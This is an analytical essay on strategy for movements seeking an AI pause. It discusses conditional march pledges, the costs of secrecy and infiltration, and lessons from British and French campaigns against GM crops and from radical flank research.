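In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march, and varied how many students in the same year and subject received it. Students who had received the incentive were more likely to attend a march a year later, even though their political beliefs had not changed. The effect lasted only where enough of their classmates had also received the incentive.

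This may be the best way to reconcile the Hong Kong evidence with the threshold model. People who hear that thousands of strangers will march may feel free to stay at home, but they have more reason to go if they hear that three of their friends will be there. It would also help explain why so few of PauseAI UK's new supporters came to the November march. Someone who signed up after reading about Coxon may have been as frightened as any founding member, but probably knew nobody who was going. A call from a local volunteer might have raised turnout more than another alarming headline.

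### The march that needs 100,000 pledges

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have proposed a march on Washington that addresses several of these obstacles. People can pledge to march for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but the pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. Their proposal, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, says that large marches can be very powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". Once 100,000 people have pledged, the organizers will schedule the march, normally with at least a month's notice.

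A person who would never join a protest of 300 people can sign up today without risking ending up at a poorly attended one. Entering an email address exposes no one to ridicule, and a public counter shows every visitor the same number of sign-ups.

The pledge does less to prevent free riding. Its condition guarantees only that the march will be big, although MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, tells supporters it means "you can be sure your presence will count". One person among 100,000 still makes very little difference, and each supporter can hope that 100,000 others will sign instead.

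At the end of May 2026 the pledge counter stood at 1,056, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked for updates. The page's designer, who posts as Raemon, had hoped that early pledges would attract more. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, written when the total was 711, Raemon guessed that visitors would start to believe in the march once the total passed 1,000. It took at least three months to rise from 711 to 1,056, and at that pace the march would be more than 70 years away. The count predates September's surge of interest, so the total may be much higher now.

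The counter partly recreates the problem that the pledge was meant to solve. Visitors no longer have to fear an empty march, but they can see that 99% of the pledges are missing and may wait until more people have signed. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the figure of "a little over 1,000" as a sign that people in AI safety aren't trying very hard. The post then urges readers to sign, so a low count can also persuade committed people that the campaign needs them, much as it did in Hong Kong. An opponent could use the same count to argue that hardly anyone cares, but a stalled counter would still embarrass the campaign less than a march that left the National Mall empty.

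Even 100,000 pledges might not produce 100,000 marchers. One person who replied to Raemon expected to be free on fewer than half of all possible dates, even with a month's notice. If that is typical, fewer than 50,000 would come. Another had signed up twice and wasn't sure whether the website had counted both sign-ups.

Several people questioned the threshold. One suggested starting with 10,000, because people who see a successful march are more willing to join the next. They cited Moscow in 2011, where the second big rally against electoral fraud was about twice the size of the first. Raemon replied that the first Moscow rally had already drawn at least 50,000 people, and that asking supporters for one big effort would tire them less than asking repeatedly. Another commenter said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000.

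These people evidently have different thresholds, but the form has the same one for everyone. Suppose 20,000 people sign and then the total stalls, although 15,000 of them would have marched in a crowd of 10,000. Under the current rule, none of them marches. If each person could enter the smallest crowd they would join, the organizers could find the largest march that everyone in it would be willing to attend.

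## What secrecy gains and costs a campaign

A campaign that hides something from its opponents usually has to hide it from most of its supporters too. The organizers of the proposed march on Washington publish their pledge total, so opponents can see how far it is from 100,000. They could avoid that embarrassment by keeping the total secret, but then supporters couldn't see whether anyone else had signed.

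### Four things a group can hide

A group can be secretive about some things and open about others. In *Covert networks*, a review of research on hidden groups, Oliver (2014) notes that identities, aims and activities can each be secret, and that the risks of exposure differ for each. For a campaign, it is useful to consider secrecy about members, plans, decisions and funders separately.

| What the group hides | What this protects against | What it costs |
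|---|---|---|
| Members | Arrest, dismissal or harassment | Politicians can't see how many supporters there are, and members can't easily recruit friends |
| Plans | Police or opponents stopping an action before it starts | Only people who already know the organizers can take part |
| Decisions | Embarrassment over quarrels and abandoned ideas | Outsiders can't correct mistakes, and ordinary members may stop trusting the leaders |
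| Funders | Pressure on donors, or embarrassment about who they are | People suspect that the donors are in charge |

Hiding members' names can be easy to justify, because exposure sometimes does them serious harm. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization. The NAACP refused, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor, noting that previously identified members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The organization was otherwise quite open, with well-known leaders and public demands. An AI company employee who fears for her job has a similar but milder reason to keep her name off a campaign's website.

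Secrecy is important for a blockade, as it was for the activists who destroyed genetically modified crops at night, but it is little use for a march. Organizers have to publicize a march so that people can attend, and in Britain they must normally give the police six days' notice.

People can speak more frankly when decisions are made in private, but their errors are also more likely to go uncorrected. When Da Rui and Fournes published PauseAI's strategy, they wrote that people had come to the assembly after the February 2026 march worried about present-day harms and had ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. A reader who had been there replied that nobody seemed to have changed their mind, and that the organizers had agreed on the demand beforehand. The reply was awkward for a group trying to raise money, but PauseAI can now check the story before repeating it.

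In a 1906 essay on secret societies, the sociologist Georg Simmel argued that secrecy protects a group completely, but only temporarily. He thought it therefore suited groups too weak to survive in the open, such as the early Christians under persecution. He also argued that discovery often destroys a group that has hidden its existence, while a known group can survive the exposure of one secret. He added that governments tend to suspect secret societies of conspiracy simply because they are secret.

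Simmel noticed that secrets are appealing regardless of their content, because people assume that anything kept from others must be important. This appeal can bind members to a closed group, but it can also lead them to overrate the group's plans.

### What the suffragettes lost by hiding

Researchers who study covert groups describe a trade-off between security and efficiency. Suppose ten activists all know and talk to each other. News travels fast, but an informer among them can identify the other nine. If they split into two groups of five that communicate only through one contact in each group, most informers could identify only four people. But every message between the groups now depends on those two contacts, and if the police arrest either of them, the groups lose touch.

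Some researchers dispute the idea that a secret group should have few connections between members, arguing that people who know each other well are less likely to betray each other. The disagreement is mostly about whether preventing the first betrayal matters more than limiting the damage afterward.

*Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea on the suffragettes, who broke the law to win British women the vote. The paper used a Home Office file that lists 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people between 1906 and 1914. For most of that time the suffragettes hid their plans but not their names. They wanted to be arrested, because trials brought publicity and the imprisonment of respectable women won sympathy. Donations and new memberships grew enormously after each of the first three escalations in tactics.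 By 1913 some suffragettes had turned to arson and bombing, which carried longer sentences, and they tried to escape arrest and stay anonymous.

The researchers counted two people as connected if they had appeared in court together, which meant they had taken part in the same action. The average defendant had between 40 and 92 connections in each of four earlier phases, but in 1913 and 1914 she had nine. The largest cluster of connected people shrank from at least 91% of defendants to 52%, and the share who stood trial alone rose from under 5% to 16%.

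Secrecy probably explains only part of why the network thinned. A crowd pushing through a police line can lead to a hundred arrests, while one or two people can start a fire, so the change of tactics would have thinned the network even without secrecy. Crossley and colleagues add that the suffragettes' leadership may have been in crisis, and that court records omit everyone the police didn't catch.

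The sociologist Bonnie Erickson argued in "Secret Societies and Social Structure" (1981) that when discovery is dangerous, groups recruit people their members already know and trust. If so, newcomers should have become rarer as the suffragettes went underground. But in the same file, 77% of those tried in 1913 and 1914 had not been in court before, slightly more than in the two previous phases. Erickson could still be right, because many of them may have been old friends of other suffragettes, which the file would not show because it covers only trials.

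A closed group may be able to grow only as fast as its members' circle of trusted friends. PauseAI UK couldn't have taken in tens of thousands of people within days in September 2026 if an existing member had needed to vouch for each one.

Secrecy may be worth its drawbacks where repression is severe. Mbabazi and Jensen (2026), in *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests*, interviewed 13 Ugandan activists who oppose an oil pipeline. Eleven were frontline protesters, all of whom had been arrested or detained. Fear of abduction and torture led them to plan protests covertly and restrict who knew what. It also affected where they lived, how they traveled and whom they spent time with. Security forces still arrested 47 people at one protest in August 2024 and 18 at another, though secrecy may have limited what the police learned from them. A group that holds lawful marches in London would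 face some of the same drawbacks and gain much less protection.

### Why a mass movement can't keep a secret

Suppose each member of a group has a 1% chance of leaking a secret. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of members, then:

chance that the secret survives = (1 − *p*)^*N*

Ten people have a 90% chance of keeping the secret. The chance falls to roughly 50% for 69 people, 37% for 100, and 5% for 300, which is about as many as marched in London in February 2026. Greater discretion would help, but a large movement would soon cancel out the benefit. If each person were a hundred times less likely to leak, 30,000 people would still have only a 5% chance of keeping the secret.

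The formula applies when members leak independently, meaning one person's leak makes nobody else more or less likely to talk. In practice, a quarrel might lead a whole circle of friends to talk at once. If leaks cluster, a secret is more likely to be kept than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where either everyone talks or nobody does, even 300 people have a 99% chance of keeping quiet.

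The formula also gives every member the same 1% chance of leaking the secret. If 99 members out of 100 are perfectly discreet and the last is a police informer, the average is still 1%, but the secret is certain to get out.

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it and when it must last longer. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it each month, ten people have a 90% chance of keeping it for one month but only a 30% chance of keeping it for a year. A few friends can therefore hide plans for a blockade next week far more easily than a large group can hide its membership for years.

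Nobody knows the true leak rate for campaign groups, and 1% may be too high. Grimes (2016) used a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to argue that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. He estimated leak rates from three real cases: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year. Even at the highest rate, a group of 300 would have a 93% chance of keeping a secret for a year.

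Grimes made these estimates low on purpose. For the Snowden case he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, although far fewer probably knew about the program, and this lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would leak. The people in his cases were also mostly government staff who could lose their careers by talking, whereas a volunteer who mentions a plan to her roommate risks very little. But all three cases were secrets that eventually came out, and including secrets that were kept would lower the estimates.

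Grimes left out discovery by outsiders. For a campaign, that may be the greater danger, because any new recruit could be a journalist or a police officer.

### Informers in open and closed groups

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a secret program called COINTELPRO to disrupt American political groups. Its targets included both the secretive Communist Party and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King led openly. Openness didn't protect King's private life. Agents bugged his hotel rooms, and in 1964 the FBI sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

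The FBI could exploit the fear of informers in closed groups. In 1964 agents planted a forged document that made William Albertson, a Communist official in New York, look like an informer. The party expelled him, although he was innocent. A group with fewer secrets would have had less reason to fear informers, and perhaps less reason to expel him so hastily.

COINTELPRO became public after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and mailed copies to newspapers. In one memo, an official recommended more interviews with activists, partly to convince them there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox." The eight burglars kept their names secret until 2014, so a very small group can sometimes keep a secret much longer than a 1% leak rate would suggest.

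In *How Social Movements Die* (2015), the political scientist Christian Davenport used police and FBI files to examine the effects of such distrust on the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organization founded in Detroit in 1968. He argues that repression did the most damage when members hadn't prepared for the form it took and when it eroded their trust in each other. Precautions can make this worse, because when leaders stop telling some members about plans, those members will wonder whether they are under suspicion. But this was only one group, and its members also quarreled about leadership and strategy, so it is hard to tell how much of its decline resulted from distrust.

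Britain has an unusually detailed public record of infiltration. The Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police, spied on political groups from 1968 to 2008. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) covers the years up to 1982. According to Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means*, the inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, found that the police should have disbanded the unit in the 1970s and that only three of the more than 1,000 groups it infiltrated were legitimate targets. He also concluded that the unit would soon have closed if the public had learned about its methods in the early 1970s. Secrecy instead allowed it to operate for more than 30 more years.

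The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* reports that the inquiry finished hearing oral evidence about the squad in September 2026. One of the last witnesses was Helen Steel, an activist whom an undercover officer had deceived into a two-year relationship. An internal police document that emerged during her evidence, probably from 2014 or 2015, listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 officers. In it, police acknowledged that officers had used these relationships partly to strengthen their cover. Campaigners say that police spies deceived at least 60 women.

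The officers in these cases got in by winning trust, which shows how hard it is for a group to protect itself by admitting only trusted people. An open group can't keep infiltrators out either, but they learn little about its plans that isn't already public. Its members can still suffer terrible personal betrayals.

Undercover police also targeted lawful mass campaigns. Heron (2026), in *How Undercover Police Targeted Britain's Socialist Parties*, disputes the police's claim that they were preventing serious disorder and subversion. Heron is not neutral, since he was reporting on a statement to the inquiry on behalf of the Stop the War Coalition and several activists.

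Much less is public about recent undercover work. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors’ Damning Report on State’s Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) says Mitting will retire in 2027 after a second interim report that will contain no recommendations. The Home Office has proposed narrower alternatives to finishing the inquiry and describes his departure as a good moment to consider whether other approaches would work better, according to Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down*. The campaigners suspect a cover-up. If ministers cut the inquiry short, AI groups may never learn much about how the police treat protesters today.

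### The call that Just Stop Oil couldn't keep private

A group planning an illegal action needs secrecy, but it also needs to recruit people it doesn't know. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, was recruiting people to climb the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stop traffic. A journalist from *The Sun* joined an online planning call, recorded it and gave the recording to the police. The protests still went ahead, and 45 people climbed gantries over four days.

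The recording became important evidence in the trial of five people for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the group, to five years in prison and the other four to four years each. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years, Daniel Shaw's and Louise Lancaster's to three, and Lucia Whittaker De Abreu's and Cressida Gethin's to two and a half.

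In a conspiracy case the agreement itself is the crime, so prosecutors didn't need to show that any of the five defendants had climbed a gantry. A journalist was able to join the call, but the people on it spoke as though it were private.

The group had no easy alternative. It might have struggled to find 45 climbers among its organizers' close friends. If it had announced the plan, as people do when they want to be arrested, the police would have had time to guard the gantries. A group planning a lawful march would have had much less to fear from a recording.

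### PauseAI's rule of working in public

PauseAI tells its members to do as much as possible in public. Its growth strategy includes the instruction "Prefer public channels over DMs" (direct messages). The group also asks members to make online meetings public and to share documents and images under open licenses. Its two main reasons are that people who can see the work can help with it and will find the group easier to trust. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists "radical transparency" as one of three ways to grow the movement, along with building an online community and supporting local groups.

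The argument that openness builds trust is fairly strong. A group that was planning a crime, or telling politicians one thing and its members another, would risk being exposed if it let strangers into its meetings. Open meetings are therefore evidence of honesty, though limited evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether the leaders settled everything in private beforehand.

The rule has exceptions. Volunteers can choose whether to appear on PauseAI's website, and the onboarding team talks to newcomers one on one. PauseAI also offers an anonymous feedback form, where volunteers may report mistakes they wouldn't want to point out publicly. So some privacy can help a group correct its errors, even though secret decisions usually make this harder.

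Working in public also has drawbacks. Opponents can read whatever supporters read, and strangers can post things that embarrass the group, as PauseAI found after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

Few closed practices at AI groups are well documented. PauseAI US vets its volunteers, and ControlAI's work with legislators presumably includes private conversations, but both groups are open about who leads them and what they want. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that secrecy is rare, because a handful of people can keep a secret for years.

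### The case for quiet negotiation

Some people in AI safety would prefer quiet talks with officials to a public movement, partly because governments can explore a compromise more easily in private. An American president who publicly offered to pause might look weak if China refused, whereas an envoy could find out privately whether China was interested.

Another argument is that a movement's founders may lose control of the support they build. AI companies could set up an industry body, win it a role in deciding which research is allowed, and then block their competitors while continuing their own work under a "safety" exemption. The companies would then be defining the regulation that campaigners had created the demand for. A few private negotiators face less of this risk, because they have no public following for others to take over.

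Negotiators can be co-opted, and AI companies have far more money and access than campaigners do. If a handful of officials make a deal in private, few people can notice a bad clause. The next government can also drop the agreement with little backlash if voters never knew or cared about it. Even a sympathetic politician like Saskia Bricmont wants to see public support first.

A campaign can combine quiet talks with public campaigning. Norman Cousins, a co-founder of the American anti-nuclear group SANE, carried private messages between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963, while talks on a nuclear test ban were stalled. After the two governments agreed on a partial ban, Cousins helped lead a public campaign for the Senate to ratify it. A treaty to pause AI would need ratification in many countries, so even discreet negotiators would eventually have to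 win public support.

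## Open and covert action against genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s, campaigners in Britain and France began destroying trial plots of genetically modified (GM) crops, such as plants altered to tolerate a weedkiller. Some came at night and hid their identities, while others came in daylight, gave the police their names and asked to stand trial. Both groups had the same target and wanted much the same thing, so their record allows an unusually close comparison of open and covert tactics within one cause.

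### From calm to moratorium

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament, notes that two early GM foods in Britain, tomato paste and a cheese made using GM yeast, had a fairly good reception. In March 1996, the health minister announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. That year GM soy began arriving at European ports, and Greenpeace blockaded ships in Liverpool and Saint-Nazaire.

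The French government yielded to opposition to GM crops before anyone had attacked a French field. In February 1997 the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the official risk commission had approved. The commission's chairman, the geneticist Axel Kahn, resigned the next day, according to *GMO case in France* (2020). Farmers first destroyed a GM crop in France that June.

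The peak in Britain came in February 1999, when a row over unpublished research on rats fed GM potatoes led the national news for eight to ten days. By that spring the big supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products. In June several European governments said they would block new approvals, which created a moratorium in practice. It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweet corn for import.

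The moratorium began a month before Greenpeace's action at Lyng and four years before the main French campaign, so neither can explain why it began. Crop destruction may have done more to keep GM crops out afterward. In March 2004 the British government was ready to license a GM maize made by Bayer, which had faced more than 50 protests in a few months. Bayer dropped the crop, though it blamed the conditions attached to the license. In January 2008 France suspended MON810, a GM maize that its farmers were already growing.

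Some of these barriers are now coming down. In March 2026, Leigh Day announced a High Court challenge to new British rules (*High Court to hear challenge over changes to regulation*, 2026). The campaigners who brought it say the rules would let some genetically engineered plants into the food supply without safety tests or labels.

### Destruction by night

*Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2012) provides the fullest comparison of the tactics, based on interviews with 58 British activists and 11 French informants. The table shows how the main forms of action differed.

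| Form | Press coverage | Courts | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert destruction, Britain | Little for most actions | Very few arrests | Small local groups |
| genetiX snowball, Britain, 1998–99 | Considerable | Injunctions, dropped cases, small fines | A handful at a time |
| Greenpeace at Lyng, 1999 | More than any other British crop destruction | Acquittal | 28 Greenpeace activists |
| Faucheurs Volontaires, France, from 2003 | Heavy and repeated | Mostly convictions with suspended sentences | About 7,000 signatories |

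Most British crop destruction was covert. The people who did it came largely from the campaigns against new roads earlier in the decade and worked in small local groups without formal members or leaders. They wanted to ruin the trials, and being caught would have hindered that. Secrecy also let people who couldn't risk a criminal charge take part.

Secrecy reduced the publicity activists received. *We stand in the Luddite legacy* (O'Brien, 2021) identifies 50 protests in British newspapers from 1996 to 2016 in which people destroyed GM crops, 33 of them covert. Yet activists had reportedly damaged 110 trial sites in 1998 and 1999 alone. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because activists could damage several sites in one night and O'Brien's search picked up only articles that mentioned protest. Still, much of the covert destruction apparently never reached the papers.

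O'Brien points out that secrecy can make it harder for the wider community to identify with an action. Anonymous groups also have few ways to explain themselves, and some in Britain tried humour. Activists in Fife left large X shapes in the fields and issued a press release in the name of aliens. Others painted one of the prehistoric stones at Avebury to look like a tomato, an act that Friends of the Earth condemned.

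### Open action in Britain

genetiX snowball, which began in July 1998, rejected secrecy. Its members told farmers and police in advance that they would act, came in daylight, pulled up no more than 100 plants each and were prepared for arrest. They hoped that each action would draw in more people until the government agreed to a five-year moratorium.

A thousand people pledged to take action, but very few did. Monsanto, the American company whose crops the group first targeted, obtained an injunction, and the members became absorbed in court cases. One activist critical of the group told Doherty and Hayes that the injunctions affected people who could lose their houses. The activist reckoned that about ten people had spent a year pulling up a couple of hundred plants, when they could have destroyed thousands in secret. The pledges to march on Washington may be just as hard to turn into action,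 although marching is legal and wouldn't put anyone's house at risk.

More people took part in protests when joining was easy. In 1999 about 500 people attended a rally beside a test site at Watlington in Oxfordshire. The organizers had planned a walk around the edge of the field, but *The Battle of Watlington*, in International Times, says nearly everyone went straight into it.

On 26 July 1999, Greenpeace's British director, Lord Melchett, and 27 others cut into a field of GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk with a tractor-drawn mower. They made no attempt to hide who they were and wore white overalls with the Greenpeace logo, but nobody outside the organization could join the action. Greenpeace hadn't consulted genetiX snowball, which had plans for the same field.

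*GM campaigners cleared of damage* (2000), from the farming news service FWi, reports that a jury acquitted all 28 defendants of theft in April 2000 but couldn't agree on the charge of criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them of that charge in September. English law allows people to damage property to protect other property, and according to The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal*, the jurors accepted this "lawful excuse".

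Greenpeace had meant to remove the whole crop, and Earth First! Action Update's *Greenpeace Trial* (2000) calls that intention crucial to the defense. genetiX snowball's limit of 100 plants looked more moderate, but it made the same defense harder to use, because pulling up 100 plants hardly protects the neighbors' crops from pollen.

The president of the National Farmers' Union called the verdict "perverse" (FWi, *Farm leader's fury at GM trial verdict*, 2000). Other courts were also lenient. In December 2000 a judge convicted five people who had pulled up GM oilseed rape in County Durham, but then wrote that any reasonable person would have pulled up more of it, and sooner.

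### The French who asked for a trial

The Faucheurs Volontaires, or "volunteer reapers", began in 2003 with help from the Confédération Paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union. The union's best-known member, José Bové, had already gone to prison for destroying GM rice. Recruits signed a charter accepting responsibility for their actions. They destroyed crops with only their hands and feet, kept their faces uncovered and carried identity cards.

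When 58 activists went to destroy a field of Monsanto maize at Poinville in August 2007, about ten police officers were waiting for them. The officers said they couldn't stop so many people. The activists handed over a list of their names and pulled up the maize. One activist recalled that a couple of officers might have helped to break the stalks.

Prosecutors preferred to charge a few leaders, so the other activists tried to get themselves charged too. After police arrested nine people at Menville in July 2004, another 222 declared themselves equally responsible. The justice minister told prosecutors to ignore such declarations, but lists of names still led to several mass trials.

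The activists usually lost in court. Courts in Orléans, Versailles and Chartres acquitted defendants, but appeal courts overturned all three verdicts. Most of those convicted received short suspended sentences and small fines, but in 2005 a Toulouse court ordered eight leaders to pay €100,000 in damages. The campaign was not a legal entity, so biotechnology companies couldn't bankrupt the organizations behind it. In 2008 parliament created a specific offense of crop destruction, with up to three years in prison for attacks on experimental fields, according to Inf'OGM, a French news service about GM crops.

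British supporters of secrecy argued that open groups would destroy less. In France, activists destroyed about half of all field trials each summer from 2004 to 2007, while British activists claimed to have damaged 91 of 476 farm-scale trials, or about a fifth. The comparison is rough, because covert groups were also active in France in 2006 and 2007 and the British figure comes from the activists themselves. Still, it suggests that a large open group can destroy as much as a small secret one.

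genetiX snowball was also open, but it attracted only a handful of participants at a time, so openness alone doesn't explain why thousands signed up in France. The French campaign had the backing of a farmers' union, Greenpeace France and other established organizations, as well as national coordination and a way of sharing legal costs. Noisette (2007), in *FRANCE*, reports that more than 500 people came to that year's assembly and set dates for two rounds of action in August.

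Because the activists gave advance notice, police and farmers who supported GM crops often met them at the fields. In 2007 some frustrated members published a rival charter for destroying crops anonymously at night.

### Why each country chose as it did

Legal risk should have made British activists more open than French ones, because English juries tended to acquit while French judges usually convicted. Doherty and Hayes, in *Having Your Day in Court*, use Scotland as a check. Scottish activists belonged to the same networks as the English but had no right to a jury in such cases, and courts convicted groups of them six times in nine months. They still used the same mix of tactics as the English. A jury acquitted one English activist over Lyng, while an Aberdeen court convicted his wife for a similar action.

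Doherty and Hayes conclude that political tradition mattered more than the likely verdict. Many British activists distrusted the state and saw no reason to submit to its courts. French activists presented themselves as citizens asking the state to do its job, and called their lawbreaking "civic" rather than "civil" disobedience. Hayes (2007) argues in *Collective action and civil disobedience* that this presentation was central to their attempt to win legitimacy.

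Crediting openness with the French results therefore requires accounting for the other differences between the two countries. The French movement also had a farmers' union and a revolutionary tradition behind it, which a British group would not have gained by copying the French charter.

Legitimacy is also hard to measure. *FRANCE* (Noisette, 2004) reports two polls from autumn 2004 about destroying GM crops. In one, conducted for seed and pesticide industry bodies, 23% of respondents approved, 56% understood but did not approve, and 18% condemned it. The other offered no middle option, and 46% approved. In American polls, support for a Pause likewise shrinks when respondents can choose a slowdown instead.

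Stopping GM crops was much more popular than pulling them up. Meunier (2008) reports that 77% of French people approved of suspending MON810. In Britain, opposition hardened before most of the open actions. *MORI poll shows growing number are against GM crops* (Tasker, 1998) reports that 77% favored a ban in a June 1998 survey, which an anti-GM group had commissioned. So the Faucheurs may have succeeded with a public that agreed with them about GM crops but was divided about pulling them up.

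### A guide to pausing AI?

Charlie Harrison, who posts online as charlieh943, studied the GM protests to find out whether protest could bring about an AI pause led by the United States alone. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history, surveyed six expert historians and spent another ten hours on social movement research. He had joined several AI protests himself, when such protests were only months old.

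Harrison was 50–60% confident that GM crops were a useful comparison for AI. In both cases small groups opposed powerful companies, and no disaster had yet confirmed the groups' warnings. He found no GM protest in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of participants, which is encouraging for AI groups whose marches draw hundreds. He advised AI campaigners to talk about injustice more than probabilities, to ally with artists and not to sabotage chip production.

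He still thought a pause was unlikely to come soon, mainly because few politicians seemed to want one, whereas GM campaigners had Green parties in government. He also thought much depended on "trigger events", shocking incidents that make the public recognize a problem, and suggested that a strike by AI safety researchers might be one.

Events since then have favored the campaigners on both points. Two members of Congress have proposed a pause, and the AI news of September 2026 set off the rush to join PauseAI UK. BSE, though unrelated to genetic modification, had similarly helped the campaign against GM food by making people doubt official assurances about what they ate. The Independent reported that in a poll for the British government, only 35% trusted ministers to make decisions on biotechnology.

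The comparison with AI is weaker for consumer boycotts. Someone who distrusted GM soy could protect her family by buying another brand, and she gave up very little, since GM food offered her no obvious benefit. Someone who stops using a chatbot loses a useful tool and is no safer from superintelligence. Free riding would therefore weaken an AI boycott badly, though it hardly affected the GM boycott.

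Supermarkets gave GM campaigners another advantage because they could buy from other suppliers and had no stake in Monsanto. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and its rivals followed within about a year. By contrast, several companies that sell access to AI also build it or own shares in the companies that do. Harrison added that AI companies were spending far ahead of their profits, so losing some customers might not deter them.

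Trial crops were also unusually exposed because they stood outdoors for months, near villages, at locations that the British government published. AI training runs are not exposed in this way. Data centers are the closest equivalent because they have neighbors, but a company that can't build in one town can try another.

GM companies also moved, including the French seed company Limagrain, which took its trials out of Europe. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. Someone who wanted GM crops kept out of Norfolk could count this as a victory, but an AI pause that merely moved the most dangerous training to another country would be close to worthless to someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction.

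Europe's political structure also helped opponents of genetically modified crops. A few governments could hold up approvals of these crops for the whole European Union, and each could restrict planting in its own territory without waiting for the rest of the world. Harrison thought the United States might manage a temporary AI pause alone because of its control over advanced chips. PauseAI's treaty would need many governments to agree, and any of them could refuse.

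### Winning against the scientists

Most plant scientists thought the campaign was wrong about safety. In a 1999 report that Prospect's *Against anti-science* praises as thorough, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics judged the GM food then on sale safe to eat. In 2003 some 1,400 French scientists and researchers signed a petition against the destruction of GM crop trials. Times Higher Education's *Has the GM backlash blighted British botany?* reports a survey of British scientists working with GM plants, in which 43% said they would move abroad or choose another field if they were starting again. Replying to a reader, Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops and that the scientific consensus was that they are safe.

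The campaigners were partly right. The British farm trials found that growing some of the crops was worse for wildlife and growing others was better. A safety test also can't settle whether a few companies should own patents on seeds.

The objection still matters for anyone who wants to copy the campaign. If these tactics can defeat a technology that most experts consider safe, their success is weak evidence that a cause is right. A legislator who remembers the campaign against GM crops has a reason to discount the next warning, just as she would discount a crowd that turns up regardless of the facts.

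Many of the people who know AI best, including some inside the companies, share the campaigners' fear. GM campaigners mostly lacked this kind of support, and AI campaigners could easily lose it. The rat study of 1999 gave the GM campaign its best fortnight of publicity before other scientists had been able to check it. An AI group that campaigned on a similarly shaky result might get similar publicity but lose the support of the researchers whose word persuades other people.

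## Lawbreaking, violence and their effect on moderate groups

Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM crops but still condemned the activists who painted a prehistoric stone at Avebury. Moderate groups often distance themselves from radicals because they expect to share the blame for what radicals do. Some researchers think moderates overestimate this risk, and that a radical group can even make moderates more popular.

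### Contrast and association

Radicals can help moderates through contrast. Someone who has just read about activists chaining OpenAI's doors shut may find a lawful march past the same building reasonable. Radicals can also harm moderates through association, when people treat all of AI's opponents as one group and assume the marchers would chain doors too if they dared.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. White donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP when more radical ones were active, and Haines found no white backlash.

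Donation records can't show that the radicals caused the increase in moderates' funding. Growing attention to civil rights might have raised donations to all the groups, or radicals might have turned to drastic tactics because moderates were already attracting the money. To isolate the radicals' effect, researchers have to control what people learn about each group.

### Small gains for moderates

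*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on how radical factions affect support for moderate ones. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals. It either held peaceful marches, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

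Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty to farm animals. The second experiment used the same design with climate groups. The table shows how the moderate group's average rating varied with the other group's tactics. The two experiments used different scales.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights: other group peaceful | Animal rights: other group radical | Climate: other group peaceful | Climate: other group radical |
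|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

These differences are all too large to attribute to chance, and all favor contrast over association, but they are small. The gain in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

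In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99. This drop was about four times the size of the moderate group's gain in support.

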